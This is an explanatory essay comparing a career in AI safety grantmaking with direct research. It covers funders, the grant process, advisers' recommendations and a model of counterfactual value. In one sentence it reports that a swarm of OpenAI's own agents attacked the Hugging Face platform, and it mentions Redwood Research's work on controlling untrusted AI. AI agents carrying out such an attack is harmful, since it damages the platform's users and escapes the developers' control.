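# Grantmaking or direct work: which career does more for AI safety?

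## What do AI safety grantmakers do, and how does it differ from direct work?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophes that could threaten humanity. People in the field do technical research on AI systems, work on policy, and run the organisations and training programmes that support both. Philanthropists pay for a large part of this through foundations and funds, which employ grantmakers to find, investigate and recommend grants. Large foundations often call these grantmakers program officers. Direct work is the usual name for the work these grants fund.

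The career question arises when a funder offers a job to someone who could do AI safety research herself. In that job, she would decide which researchers get money. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest AI safety funder. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that some of the people he tries to recruit think they would do about as much good in a safety job at a big AI company, where they could earn millions of dollars a year, as working for him.

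### From first conversation to renewal

A grant at Coefficient Giving usually starts when a grantmaker notices people with an idea, such as two researchers who want to leave an AI company and start a small laboratory, and arranges a conversation. The organisation also sometimes runs open calls. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the grantmaker then writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who decides whether the idea deserves more time. This early check spares applicants from preparing detailed information for a grant that has little chance. Staff often skip it for renewals of similar size, and a few senior people hold small discretionary pools that they can spend without the standard approval. The grantmaker must also tell the approvers about any conflict of interest at the start, and the organisation's lawyers may then recommend an independent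 reviewer or ask the grantmaker to step aside.

The main investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicants' time; complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. The grantmaker asks what the pair want to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what they would do with a larger or smaller sum. Grantmakers rely less on calculation than one might expect. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, lists their usual tools as personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar past grants, with rough estimates for sub-questions such as how many people will attend a conference. 80,000 Hours is an advice organisation whose main funder is Coefficient, and the review's author used to work there.

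Applicants have a reason to present themselves well, so the grantmaker also talks to people who have worked closely with them and asks neutral experts to judge their output. The 80,000 Hours review combines several real cases into an example of an applicant whose last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates. They have since taken anger management training and seem to get along with their current team. The grantmaker has to decide, without much help from technical knowledge of AI, whether to mark the proposal down anyway and how to monitor the situation if it is funded.

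The funder also has to settle the grant's conditions. It might leave the money unrestricted or limit it to one part of the work, and it might promise more if the laboratory hits certain milestones. Sometimes a grantmaker likes the team but doubts the plan, and offers to fund a different project.

A longer write-up goes to the grantmaker's manager and senior leadership, who often decide within a week or two. Coefficient then usually recommends the grant to its own grantmaking entity or to an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out the legal checks and pays the grant. More than 99.5% of internally approved grants are paid, so the internal decision in effect determines whether a grant is funded. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for individuals and most US nonprofits, and 76 days for universities abroad. The grantmaker then checks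 in with the grantee, commonly every six months. As the money runs out, the grantmaker begins a new investigation, which gives more weight to what the grantee has done so far.

Coefficient's AI teams now often move faster than this. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) says that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Renewals can also be much larger than earlier grants. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, got $68 million for three years, more than double Coefficient's support over the previous four.

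### Passive and active grantmaking

In passive grantmaking, applicants send in proposals and the grantmaker evaluates them. Besides accepting or rejecting a proposal, the grantmaker can ask for a more ambitious budget, change the length of the grant or suggest a hire the applicant had not considered. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits people to run it.

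In a recruitment post titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient, divides grantmaking slightly more finely, into incoming proposals, renewals of past grants, and new grantees that the funder sets out to create. His teams had shifted towards creating grantees as they came to expect powerful AI sooner, because nobody had sent good applications for many of the gaps they saw, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and a larger supply of specialised outside auditors. Creating a grantee takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls to free up time for this work.

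Active grantmaking can mean encouraging an existing organization to start a new program. Julian Hazell, who worked as a grantmaker at Coefficient for two and a half years, noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, he suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, until then a research group, launch a fellowship for practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

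Many funding programmes mix the two styles. Staff decide what the field needs, publish a request for proposals, and evaluate the applications. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed research areas and offered roughly $40 million over five months, with grants ranging from small sums for access to AI models to seed money for a new organisation. Berger credits that call with helping to raise Coefficient's technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. The foundation planned to make most grants between $100,000 and $2 million, with a final decision within eight weeks.

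Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, objects that the ordinary grant application makes one person diagnose a problem in the field, design the project and nominate themselves to run it. She points to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that pays $10,000 for proposals it publishes, accepts them from people who don't want to lead the project, and helps find someone who does.

Grantmakers spend a good part of their time on work other than passive or active grantmaking. Hazell guessed that this took up about a third of his own time, and included things such as advising grantees on strategy, writing memos on where the money should go, training other grantmakers and introducing people who ought to work together. He acknowledged that colleagues might report something very different, but other accounts fit his. Alex Lawsen, a senior program officer at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours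 that he had done a fair amount of headhunting, especially for board members. Another grantmaker travelled abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation.

### Direct work and who pays for it

Direct work means doing the research, engineering, policy, advocacy or organisation-building oneself. It includes jobs outside research, such as running a training programme, and much of it does not depend on grants.

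Grant-funded safety work happens mostly at nonprofits and universities. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they can't be trusted, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse an attack that a swarm of OpenAI's own agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Berger, Coefficient's CEO, said in an interview that infrastructure of this kind would clearly not exist without philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He has an interest in saying so as the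 funder, but the claim is plausible in Redwood's case.

AI companies fund their own safety teams and compete for the same people. This was already happening when AI Impacts (2017) noted that several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised spending on safety more than output because the companies paid so much better. Governments are the other large employer. The US, the UK and other countries have set up AI safety institutes, although Berger told Smith that these have had trouble keeping staff. The UK institute also runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as philanthropic funds.

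A researcher may spend six months on one question and finish with a paper under her own name, while a grantmaker needs a working knowledge of many questions, often at short notice. Hazell, for example, had to learn quickly about American tort law, hiring problems in the EU, and how AI companies monitor their models after release. A single request for proposals can bring in 500 projects. The grantmaker produces a decision and a memo that few outsiders read, and the result then depends mainly on the grantee.

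People don't always have to choose between grantmaking and direct work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on part-time recommenders. It had twelve in 2026, and its main round that year recommended about $63 million across 115 grants. A researcher could do this for part of the year without changing careers.

### How much money, and how few people

80,000 Hours says donors spent around $9 million on AI safety in 2017. The figure appears to come from an estimate published by AI Impacts that included company spending as well as donations, so donors probably gave less.

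Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that it had given over $400 million on its own in 2025. Its September 2026 post gives a figure of $351 million for that year, but this covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (growing the supply of people and organisations). The post's list doesn't include policy, which may explain the gap. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a grants platform, gets $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's funds in its public database.

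Growth was even faster in 2026. By September, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025 on the same measure. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because creating new organisations takes time.

The other funders are much smaller. Manifund's best guesses for 2026 are $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, $100 million each from Macroscopic Ventures and the Astralis Foundation, and $64 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anthropic's stock-market debut may bring more. Its co-founders' pledges to charity were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, though only part of that is likely to go to AI safety.

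Very few people direct this money. In March 2026 Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents (FTE, where two half-time workers count as one) were investigating and recommending AI safety grants worldwide. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and called it low-confidence. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in adjacent jobs raised his estimate to between 70 and 90.

Newer figures suggest that Hazell's range is now too low. By November, Manifund counted 43 people on AI-focused teams among Coefficient's 119 grants staff, which would put one funder in the middle of his range for the entire field. In the July version of its digest, Manifund had guessed about 30 out of 70. Some of the increase must come from hiring and some may come from better counting, and "staff working on grants" is a looser category than Hazell's. Still, even twice his upper figure would be a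 small number of people for the amount of money involved.

### Leverage, counterfactual impact and the funding bar

Grantmakers have leverage because their funding decisions affect the work of many other people. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project by some students who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. The project became MATS, which now trains several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This example shows how much can follow from a small grant, but Berger chose it because it went well, so it is weak evidence about the average grant.

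Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Catherine Brewer, an associate program officer at Coefficient, described to 80,000 Hours a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant would probably not have happened had Coefficient moved more slowly. If she is right, the organisation exists because of the grant, but if another funder would have paid a month later, the grant only let it start a month sooner. Similarly, a grantmaker is replaceable to the extent that the next candidate would have funded the same projects.

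The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient as saying that its global health and wellbeing grants must produce a thousand dollars of benefit for each dollar spent. 80,000 Hours puts the figure at two thousand and notes that it varies from year to year. Coefficient counts a dollar of benefit as roughly the good that a dollar does for someone earning $50,000 a year. If the bar is a thousand, a grant that produces $10,000 of benefit per dollar is at ten times the bar. Coefficient would turn down a grant that produces $600 per dollar, even though it would do a lot of good.

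Coefficient does not use this multiplier for AI safety, so its grantmakers in that field have no common unit for judging whether a proposal clears the bar. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post named five well-regarded organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but he said that some good organisations could spend more money usefully and still fall below the bar.

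## What do career advisers recommend?

80,000 Hours reviewed grantmaking as a career in 2015 and 2026, and published a more general profile in between. Its reasons changed considerably, but it recommended the career each time, concluding that for someone well suited to the work "it may be the best way for you to have a social impact".

80,000 Hours lists both grantmaking and technical AI safety research among its top-recommended careers, and none of this advice ranks grantmaking above research.

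### 2015: a large budget and little freedom

The first review, 80,000 Hours' *Foundation grantmaker*, covered foundations in general and didn't specifically address AI safety. Roman Duda, who wrote it, estimated that a program officer at a major foundation has a budget of about $10 million a year, but little say over most of it. The president and board choose the causes, such as global health, and a program director usually chooses the interventions, such as malaria nets. The officer then picks nonprofits to deliver the nets, usually subject to the board's approval. Duda suspected that some of the biggest room for improvement was in choosing causes, which even fairly senior grantmakers rarely control.

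Duda still recommended the job, at least for people who could reach program officer level at a foundation working on a promising cause. Even a slightly better use of so much money could do a lot of good. Funders can also change what nonprofits do. Good Ventures pushed the charity evaluator GiveWell to think about how it would allocate very large sums, and Open Philanthropy grew out of that. Duda also counted the pay as an advantage. The Gates and Ford foundations matched staff donations three to one, so a well-paid officer could give away a lot, although he acknowledged that the matching money would have gone to grants anyway. 80,000 Hours has since dropped the argument about matching.

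Duda based his review on fairly little evidence, and 80,000 Hours labelled it a medium-depth investigation. He drew on Kerry Vaughan's three years at the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, four interviews with foundation grantmakers, GiveWell's blog posts, and job advertisements. His best-documented numbers, on pay and entry requirements, come from salary surveys and job advertisements. He gave no source for the $10 million figure.

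Duda made an exception to his worry about constraints for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He called a job there "very promising" because it was willing to work on many causes, published its reasoning, and had chosen areas that 80,000 Hours already considered unusually effective. The later reviews build much more on this exception than on his account of ordinary foundations.

### The general profile: too few people to vet projects

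By 2021, 80,000 Hours counted grantmaking among its "priority paths", the careers it thought most promising, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). An early version of its general profile, *Grantmaker focused on pressing world problems*, also called grantmaking a priority path. The later version, *Grantmaking*, drops the term but still recommends the career.

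This profile's argument starts from donors who want to give more but can't find enough good projects. 80,000 Hours blamed a shortage of people able to run projects in the most important areas and a shortage of grantmakers able to vet proposals or come up with new ones. It thought vetting was necessary because a randomly chosen project would do little good on average and might make things worse. The shortage of people to run projects is an argument for direct work, and 80,000 Hours did not try to work out which shortage was more severe.

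In its profile, 80,000 Hours estimates that top grantmakers in effective altruism create as much value each year as millions or even tens of millions of dollars in donations. It also estimates that grantmakers at large foundations oversee $5–40 million a year, while small-scale grantmakers oversee several million. It cites no interviews or data for these figures. Its one worked example, a 10% improvement on $10 million, comes to about $1 million, so reaching tens of millions would require a much larger budget or a much larger improvement. The estimate of value also covers only the best grantmakers, so it doesn't show what a typical new hire achieves.

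80,000 Hours still warned about Duda's constraint, that most foundations are unwilling to change their focus areas. It considered the choice of focus areas the most important decision a funder makes. But the constraint matters much less to someone who joins a funder whose priorities they already share, and the profile was mainly about funders of that kind.

### Is grantmaking a path or a stage?

Ollie Base had spent about a third of his time making grants at what is now Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. He agreed with most of the general profile but objected to its treating grantmaking as a career path. He considers it a set of skills, or a stage people reach after becoming excellent generalists in a particular field. He said his evidence was anecdotal and came partly from his own experience. He had not been a good fit for the Longview job, mostly because he knew too little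 about most of the areas it covered to assess proposals properly.

Base thought a grantmaker needs at least four things:

- a bird's-eye view of the field, including which projects exist, who is doing what and how past work has turned out;
- a theory of change, meaning an account of what has to happen to solve the problem and why it hasn't happened already;
- a strong network, with people who can pick up the phone and explain whether a new project might work;
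- enough technical knowledge to vet a proposal quickly and spot its errors.

Base worried that talk of a "path" would lead young people to practise judging projects before they understood any field, or to apply for a handful of junior jobs, get rejected and give up. He described a student who wanted to make AI safety grants but had little to say about the main approaches to alignment, because they were "more of a people person". He expected that very few people could be strong grantmakers in a field as technical as AI safety, and that nearly all of those who could would already be leading researchers.

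80,000 Hours staff read a draft of this criticism and accepted much of it. They put more emphasis on becoming skilled in an area before making grants in it, and 80,000 Hours now includes Base's list, lightly edited, in its advice on assessing fit. They kept the word "path" because they use it for any job, or set of jobs, that a person can do for many years and that could be one of the most valuable phases of their career. Base had no strong objection to the label once the caveats were included.

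So the two sides ended up disagreeing about little more than a word. The point about sequence matters more for the choice between grantmaking and direct work. If Base is right, most people face this choice after several years of research or policy work rather than when they graduate. By then they have become good at that work, and the field loses more if they stop doing it.

### 2026: an urgent recommendation

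The August 2026 review is the first of the three specifically about AI safety, and 80,000 Hours labels it an in-depth investigation. It came about because several funders told 80,000 Hours they were worried about finding enough people to handle the expected growth in donations.

The author quotes Base (under his current surname, Rodriguez) as saying that grantmaking is "more like a skill than a path", and advises most readers to build up knowledge of AI safety in another role first. But the requirements for entry are lower than Base had in mind. A grantmaker needs at least a basic understanding of AI safety and ideally professional experience in it, though expertise in another relevant field can make up for a weaker background. For example, a cybersecurity expert or a grantmaker from a major foundation might be a strong candidate after learning the basics. The author encourages people to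 apply if a role seems to fit, partly because "the need is urgent".

In 2015 Duda described grantmaking as a job with roughly 40-hour weeks, a good deal of autonomy and satisfied staff. The 2026 review also describes the work as fulfilling and autonomous, but it warns of high pressure, since declining to renew a grant can cost people their jobs.

The main claims in the 2026 review rest on quite different kinds of support:

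| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Coefficient gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 | An unpublished figure that Coefficient shared with the author |
| All philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion | The author's best guess, based on Coefficient's total giving and an outside estimate of its share |
| Anthropic staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year, across all causes | A forecast by Nan Ransohoff, which assumes both companies go public |
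| Staff capacity limits how much funders give | Reports from Coefficient's grantmakers and other major funders |
| A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million | Luke Muehlhauser's recruitment post |
| Many projects might fail or stagnate without a particular grantmaker | Grantmakers' accounts of individual grants |
| The field needs dozens more grantmakers | An inference from expected growth, with no calculation shown |

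The numbers are therefore mostly evidence that there is a lot of money and will probably be more. For the claim that an additional grantmaker would make much difference, the review relies on people at funders, and Coefficient was recruiting at the time. They may still be right. Grantmakers are well placed to know whether they have a backlog of proposals, but much less able to know what would have happened to the projects they funded if they had taken another job.

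Muehlhauser's figure is at least roughly plausible. Dividing the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit in 2026 by the 43 people on its AI-focused teams gives about $23 million per person, slightly below his range. The author also notes that a junior grantmaker at another funder probably won't move $30 million, though a few million can still pay dozens of people for several years.

The weakest part of the review is its evidence for how much good the grants do. It cites Coefficient's multiplier for global health grants and argues in a footnote that Coefficient presumably doesn't see its AI safety grants as substantially less valuable, since otherwise it wouldn't make them. This shows that Coefficient believes in its grants, but the belief could be wrong. The review's historical successes, such as the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and the work that led to the birth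 control pill, come from other fields and were picked because they turned out well. They show that philanthropy can have enormous effects, which few people would dispute.

The list of drawbacks is more convincing, because grantmakers have little reason to invent them. One said it was hard to believe positive feedback from people who might want money. Some regretted grants they now consider harmful, including funding for advocacy that caused a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach. Several found it stressful to keep noticing gaps they could fill themselves if they were willing to change jobs.

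### Who pays the advisers

The 2026 review discloses both ties to Coefficient, the funding and the former job, at the top of the page. The general profile mentioned grants received from Coefficient only in passing, next to its recommendations to work there.

80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists total donations of over £20 million from Coefficient Giving, made in nine of the ten years from 2017 to 2026. The next donor on the list gave between £1 million and £2 million. For scale, 80,000 Hours had raised about £30.9 million from all sources by May 2024. Coefficient thinks career guidance may be some of its highest-leverage grantmaking, but admits that the results are harder to evaluate than those of its other grants.

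Money can't explain everything here, since Duda praised Open Philanthropy two years before the first donation on that list. A shared outlook probably explains a good part of it, as both organisations come out of effective altruism and agree about which problems matter most. The choice of sources matters more to a reader in practice. The three grantmakers the 2026 author names as interviewees (Catherine Brewer, Julian Hazell and Alex Lawsen) all work or used to work at Coefficient. The review contains no account from anyone who considered a grantmaking job and chose research instead, the obvious person to ask about the other side of the decision.

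### A more cautious view

Probably Good, another career advice organisation, published its own profile, *Grantmaking* (2021). Christians for Impact's *Should you be a Christian Grantmaker?* (2024) draws heavily on that profile and adds interviews with experts.

The guide calls grantmaking potentially promising, though often not a sensible focus early in a career. A grantmaker could do an enormous amount of good if they have real discretion over large sums, can choose between options that differ substantially in value, and have better judgement than other grantmakers in the field. According to the guide, many grantmakers don't meet these conditions and make little counterfactual difference even when they allocate very large amounts. This warning is stronger than any in the 2026 review, which raises the question of marginal impact but mostly answers it in grantmakers' favour.

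Christians for Impact also suggest that grantmakers are most needed in fields that have significant funding but still can't support most of their promising projects. If a field has very little money, there is not much to allocate, and if nearly every good project gets funded anyway, the grantmaker's choices matter less. By this test, rapid growth in AI safety funding creates more work for grantmakers, but if money grows much faster than the supply of good projects, choosing between projects becomes less valuable and creating new ones becomes more valuable. The experts behind the guide would probably agree, since many of them thought they had made the most difference through active grantmaking.

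Probably Good is a separate organisation, but it isn't financially independent of the funder either. Open Philanthropy's *Probably Good — General Support* (2022) records a grant of $300,000 in February 2022, after the profile first came out. Open Philanthropy made three more grants to it by the end of 2024, bringing the total to about $3 million. Any influence the money had on the advice did not remove the caution that Christians for Impact took up in 2024.

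Christians for Impact make an exception for foundations within effective altruism, such as Open Philanthropy, because these give junior staff more responsibility and promote people faster. They recommend working at such foundations but admit they may be biased because they belong to the same community. Their caution therefore applies least to Open Philanthropy, which dominates AI safety funding. Even so, they list direct work in nonprofits first among the alternatives. They think it can do just as much good, depending on the field and the person's skills, and that most people will need the experience before a foundation hires them.

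## How can the value of directing grants be compared with the value of one person's research?

Christians for Impact warned that many grantmakers allocate very large sums and still make little difference. This can happen because the money would be spent without them. If a particular grantmaker weren't there, most of a $30 million budget would still go to other projects, or to the same projects a little later, and would do some good. The grantmaker deserves credit only for the improvement over that outcome, which is worth much less than $30 million. Coefficient Giving writes that its "ultimate goal isn't to move money".

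Hazell suggests that people choosing between the two careers imagine having $10–30 million and a year to think of projects, vet founders and issue calls for proposals. They can then compare what they could make happen with what they would produce in that year as a single researcher or policy specialist. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, including computing and support, the money would pay for 40 to 120 researchers for that year. Hazell tells people to discount for what would have happened anyway, and he doesn't claim that the answer is always obvious. But he doesn't say how large the discount should be, although the answer depends almost entirely on its size.

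### Measuring the difference a grantmaker makes

It helps to measure everything in dollars spent at the funding bar, so that $1 million spent at three times the bar counts as $3 million. The value of a year of grantmaking is roughly:

Value = k × [D1 × (m1 − m0) + D2 × m × d]

- D1 is the money that the grantmaker redirects from one use to another.
- m1 is the value per dollar of that money with this grantmaker, and m0 is its value per dollar without them.
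- D2 is the money that goes out a year sooner because of the grantmaker.
- m is the value per dollar of that money, and d is the share of the value that a year's wait would destroy.
- k is the share of all this that no replacement would have achieved.

Crediting a grantmaker with the whole budget means setting k to one and m0 to zero. This assumes that nobody else could have done any of the job and that the donor's money would otherwise have done no good.

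No dollar should count as both redirected and sped up. Suppose a grantmaker makes $20 million of grants 10% better and pays out another $10 million a year early, which avoids a 30% loss. If all the money is at the bar, the improvement is worth $2 million and the earlier payment $3 million, for a total of $5 million before the discount for replaceability. Applying both benefits to the full $30 million would greatly overstate the total, at $12 million. Money that would have waited a year and then gone to a worse project belongs in D1, with m0 set at what it would have achieved after the wait. For example, if $1 million goes to a project at three times the bar now, and would otherwise have gone next year to one worth 0.8 times the bar, the gain is $2.2 million.

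If a researcher costs c and her work is worth r times its cost, she contributes about r × c. A researcher exactly at the funding bar has an r of 1, since a funder would only just be willing to pay for her. A researcher's contribution is worth less if someone else would have done similar research in her place. Strictly, we should also subtract the cost of employing the grantmaker and the researcher, but this doesn't affect the comparison if they cost about the same.

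### How good does the researcher have to be?

Suppose a grantmaker directs $30 million to projects that are 10% better than those at the funding bar, which would otherwise have received the money. The improvement is worth $3 million. A researcher who costs $250,000 matches this if her work is worth 12 times its cost.

If the next candidate for the grantmaking job would have achieved 80% of the same improvement, k is 0.2, the gain falls to $600,000, and the researcher only needs an r of 2.4. The gain is then 2% of the budget, so the discount that Hazell left open is 98%. All these inputs are illustrative, and k is particularly contested because funders say they often have no next candidate.

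The figure of 2.4 also assumes that nobody could replace the researcher. If a substitute would have done half as well in her job, the break-even rises to 4.8. If she is as replaceable as the grantmaker, it goes back to 12. Counting replaceability in one career but not the other can therefore change the break-even by a factor of five.

The 80,000 Hours example of a 10% improvement on $10 million doesn't discount for replaceability. A $250,000 researcher would match that gain at an r of 4. If k were 0.2, the break-even r would be only 0.8, so any researcher who is good enough to get funded and whom nobody would have replaced would do more good than this grantmaker. The case for grantmaking is much weaker at a small funder unless the grantmaker is hard to replace or improves the grants by well over 10%.

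The right value of D1 can differ from the total of the grants with a person's name on them. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* illustrates this with GiveWell, which at the time had about 25 employees and moved around $100 million a year, or $4 million per employee. A recruit who made all its recommendations 3% better would add $3 million a year. That would easily cover a $100,000 salary and management time, which 80,000 Hours deliberately valued high, at $1 million. But if the recruit improved only a $4 million share by 3%, the gain would be $120,000 and the hire would be a mistake. A grantmaker whose memo changes a whole team's strategy resembles the recruit who improves every recommendation, while one who handles renewals that would have gone through anyway may not even improve their own share.

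80,000 Hours also defines what a hire adds as the organisation's extra impact minus salary, management time and other hiring costs. If someone else would have got the job, it subtracts that person's net value too. In its made-up example, managing any recruit takes $100,000 of a manager's time. One candidate produces $150,000 a year and the next best produces $110,000, so they are worth $50,000 and $10,000 after management time. The better candidate adds $40,000 over the other either way, but this is 27% of her output before subtracting management time and 80% afterwards. So anyone estimating k needs to know whether the value it multiplies already excludes these costs.

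### What a year's delay costs

Muehlhauser relies on D2 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He writes that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the $30 million or more that this person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient can still spend that money later, so it isn't lost.

The table shows the value of distributing $30 million one year sooner, assuming the grants are at the funding bar. It compares the grantmaker with a $250,000 researcher whom nobody would replace.

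| Share of value lost by waiting a year (d) | Gain if no replacement exists (k = 1) | Break-even r if k = 1 | Break-even r if k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.6 million | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 10% | $3 million | 12 | 2.4 |
| 30% | $9 million | 36 | 7.2 |
| 50% | $15 million | 60 | 12 |

If Muehlhauser is right that the money is waiting to be spent, k is close to 1 for this part of the job, and a d of 30% would make grantmaking more valuable than all but exceptional research. People dispute whether this much money is waiting, but even those who accept that it is still need to estimate d.

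The main reason to think d is large is that time may be short. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours argues that even a project that survives the wait could have achieved much more by starting earlier, especially if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) arrives soon. As a crude guide, an organisation that starts a year late would lose up to 20% of its value if its work is useful for only five years, and up to 5% if it is useful for twenty. The true d is somewhat smaller, because the organisation also doesn't spend a year's money.

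Waiting can also have benefits. Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches giving priorities and advises donors, thinks poorly informed donors who expect to learn more later generally do better to wait. Almost all of his friends who know a lot about donating regret their past donations, at least until recently. If a funder expects to know much more in a year, d could be zero or even negative. But spending can be the quickest way to learn. He suggests it might be well worth spending $1 million now to resolve the uncertainty around a $10 million opportunity next year.

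The value per dollar of the delayed grants also matters. A team that is short of time should put off its least valuable grants first, so the proposals left waiting will often be close to the funding bar. But the team can't rank ideas it hasn't had time to explore. Hazell says that Coefficient had a steady supply of these, and some could have been far above the bar.

### Finding a grant at ten times the bar

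An example from Stein-Perlman is a better guide to a grantmaker's value than an average improvement is. If a grantmaker finds or creates a project worth ten times the bar and gets it $1 million that would otherwise have gone to a project at the bar, this adds $9 million in value. A correct decision about a $1 million proposal near the bar, either funding one worth 1.5 times the bar or turning down one worth half of it, adds $0.5 million, one-eighteenth as much.

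By the same arithmetic, a "10% improvement" on $30 million could come from making every grant slightly better or from making a single grant of about $333,000 at ten times the bar. That one grant would produce the full $3 million even if the grantmaker made no difference to the rest of the budget. Someone who only sorted applications near the bar would need to make six correct decisions on $1 million proposals to do as well, all of which a colleague would have got wrong.

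Jake Mendel, who makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient, thinks many people misunderstand his job because they assume that the excellent grants are obvious and the grantmaker only affects the marginal ones. He writes in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by describing projects that Coefficient wants to fund, pitching research agendas to promising researchers and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. He was writing to recruit colleagues, but his description fits the arithmetic, since it would be hard for grantmakers to add much if they only chose between existing proposals and the best of these were obvious.

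The amount of money a grantmaker moves is therefore a poor measure of what they achieve, especially if they spend most of their time creating new grantees. Someone who moves $5 million from projects at the bar to projects at three times the bar adds $10 million in value, more than three times as much as the 10% improvement on $30 million.

Stein-Perlman thinks choosing between areas matters even more than choosing projects within them, because a typical project in a great area is much more than ten times as good as one in a mediocre area. A new grantmaker can only achieve that gain if the funder lets them move money between areas.

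A grantmaker can overestimate a discovery by valuing a project as if its success were certain. If a project has a 30% chance of being worth ten times the bar and is otherwise worthless, its expected value is three times the bar, and funding it adds $2 million per $1 million spent. If the chance is only 10%, its expected value equals the bar and funding it adds nothing. Projects that look outstanding are also more likely than others to be ones the grantmaker has overrated, which Stein-Perlman considers one of the most important things for a new grantmaker to understand. It is uncertain how well grantmakers judge these odds. A grantmaker can also overestimate a discovery by counting a project that another funder was about to pay for. Funding such a project mostly frees up the other funder's money, and the gain depends on what that funder does with it.

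Stein-Perlman acknowledges that many of his points come from reasoning, not from experience making grants. He and his team quantify whatever they can and rely on the results, but he thinks most people are right not to, because their estimates are often much worse than their intuition. The formula here is useful for showing which beliefs matter, but for the same reason, a grantmaker who fills in every symbol and trusts the total may make a worse decision than one who compares a few concrete projects.

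### Can several people each cause the same result?

The project at ten times the bar needed both a founder to run it and a grantmaker to find it. If either had been missing, the money would have gone to something at the bar and the world would have been $9 million worse off. So each had a counterfactual impact of $9 million, even though the total gain was only $9 million.

Stein-Perlman credits the donor with just $1 million of the project's $10 million value. If this donor hadn't given, the grantmaker could presumably have found the money by dropping another grant that only just met its funding bar, so $1 million of value would have been lost. If no other money had been available, the project would not have happened and nothing would have replaced it, so the donor's counterfactual impact would have been the full $10 million.

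These figures add up to far more than the project achieved. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) sees such results as a reason to stop relying on counterfactual impact. He proposes the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each participant's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. If no other money was available, the donor would get $4 million, and the grantmaker and founder would get $3 million each. The donor gets more because the donor's money would have done $1 million of good without the other two. The shares always add up to the total, which prevents double counting (EA Forum reference entry, *Shapley values*).

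The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit, but a person choosing a job needs to know what would be lost if they turned it down. If the donor and founder are ready and no other grantmaker would step in, turning down the job costs the world $9 million, not $3 million, and the person should use the larger figure. They should value research the same way, rather than compare a grantmaker's full counterfactual impact with a researcher's share of the credit. A researcher may need a donor, a manager and several colleagues, but she can still count everything that would be lost without her.

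Counterfactual calculations go wrong when people forget what others gave up. Suppose a researcher whose own work is worth $6 million leaves it to become a grantmaker. She persuades a founder, whose current work is also worth $6 million, to start a project worth $10 million. Each can reason that the project wouldn't exist without them and that they gave up only $6 million of work for it. But together they gave up $12 million of work for a $10 million project, before counting the cost of the grant. The grantmaker could have avoided this mistake by subtracting the founder's forgone work from the project's value, which would put her contribution at $4 million, less than the value of the research she left.

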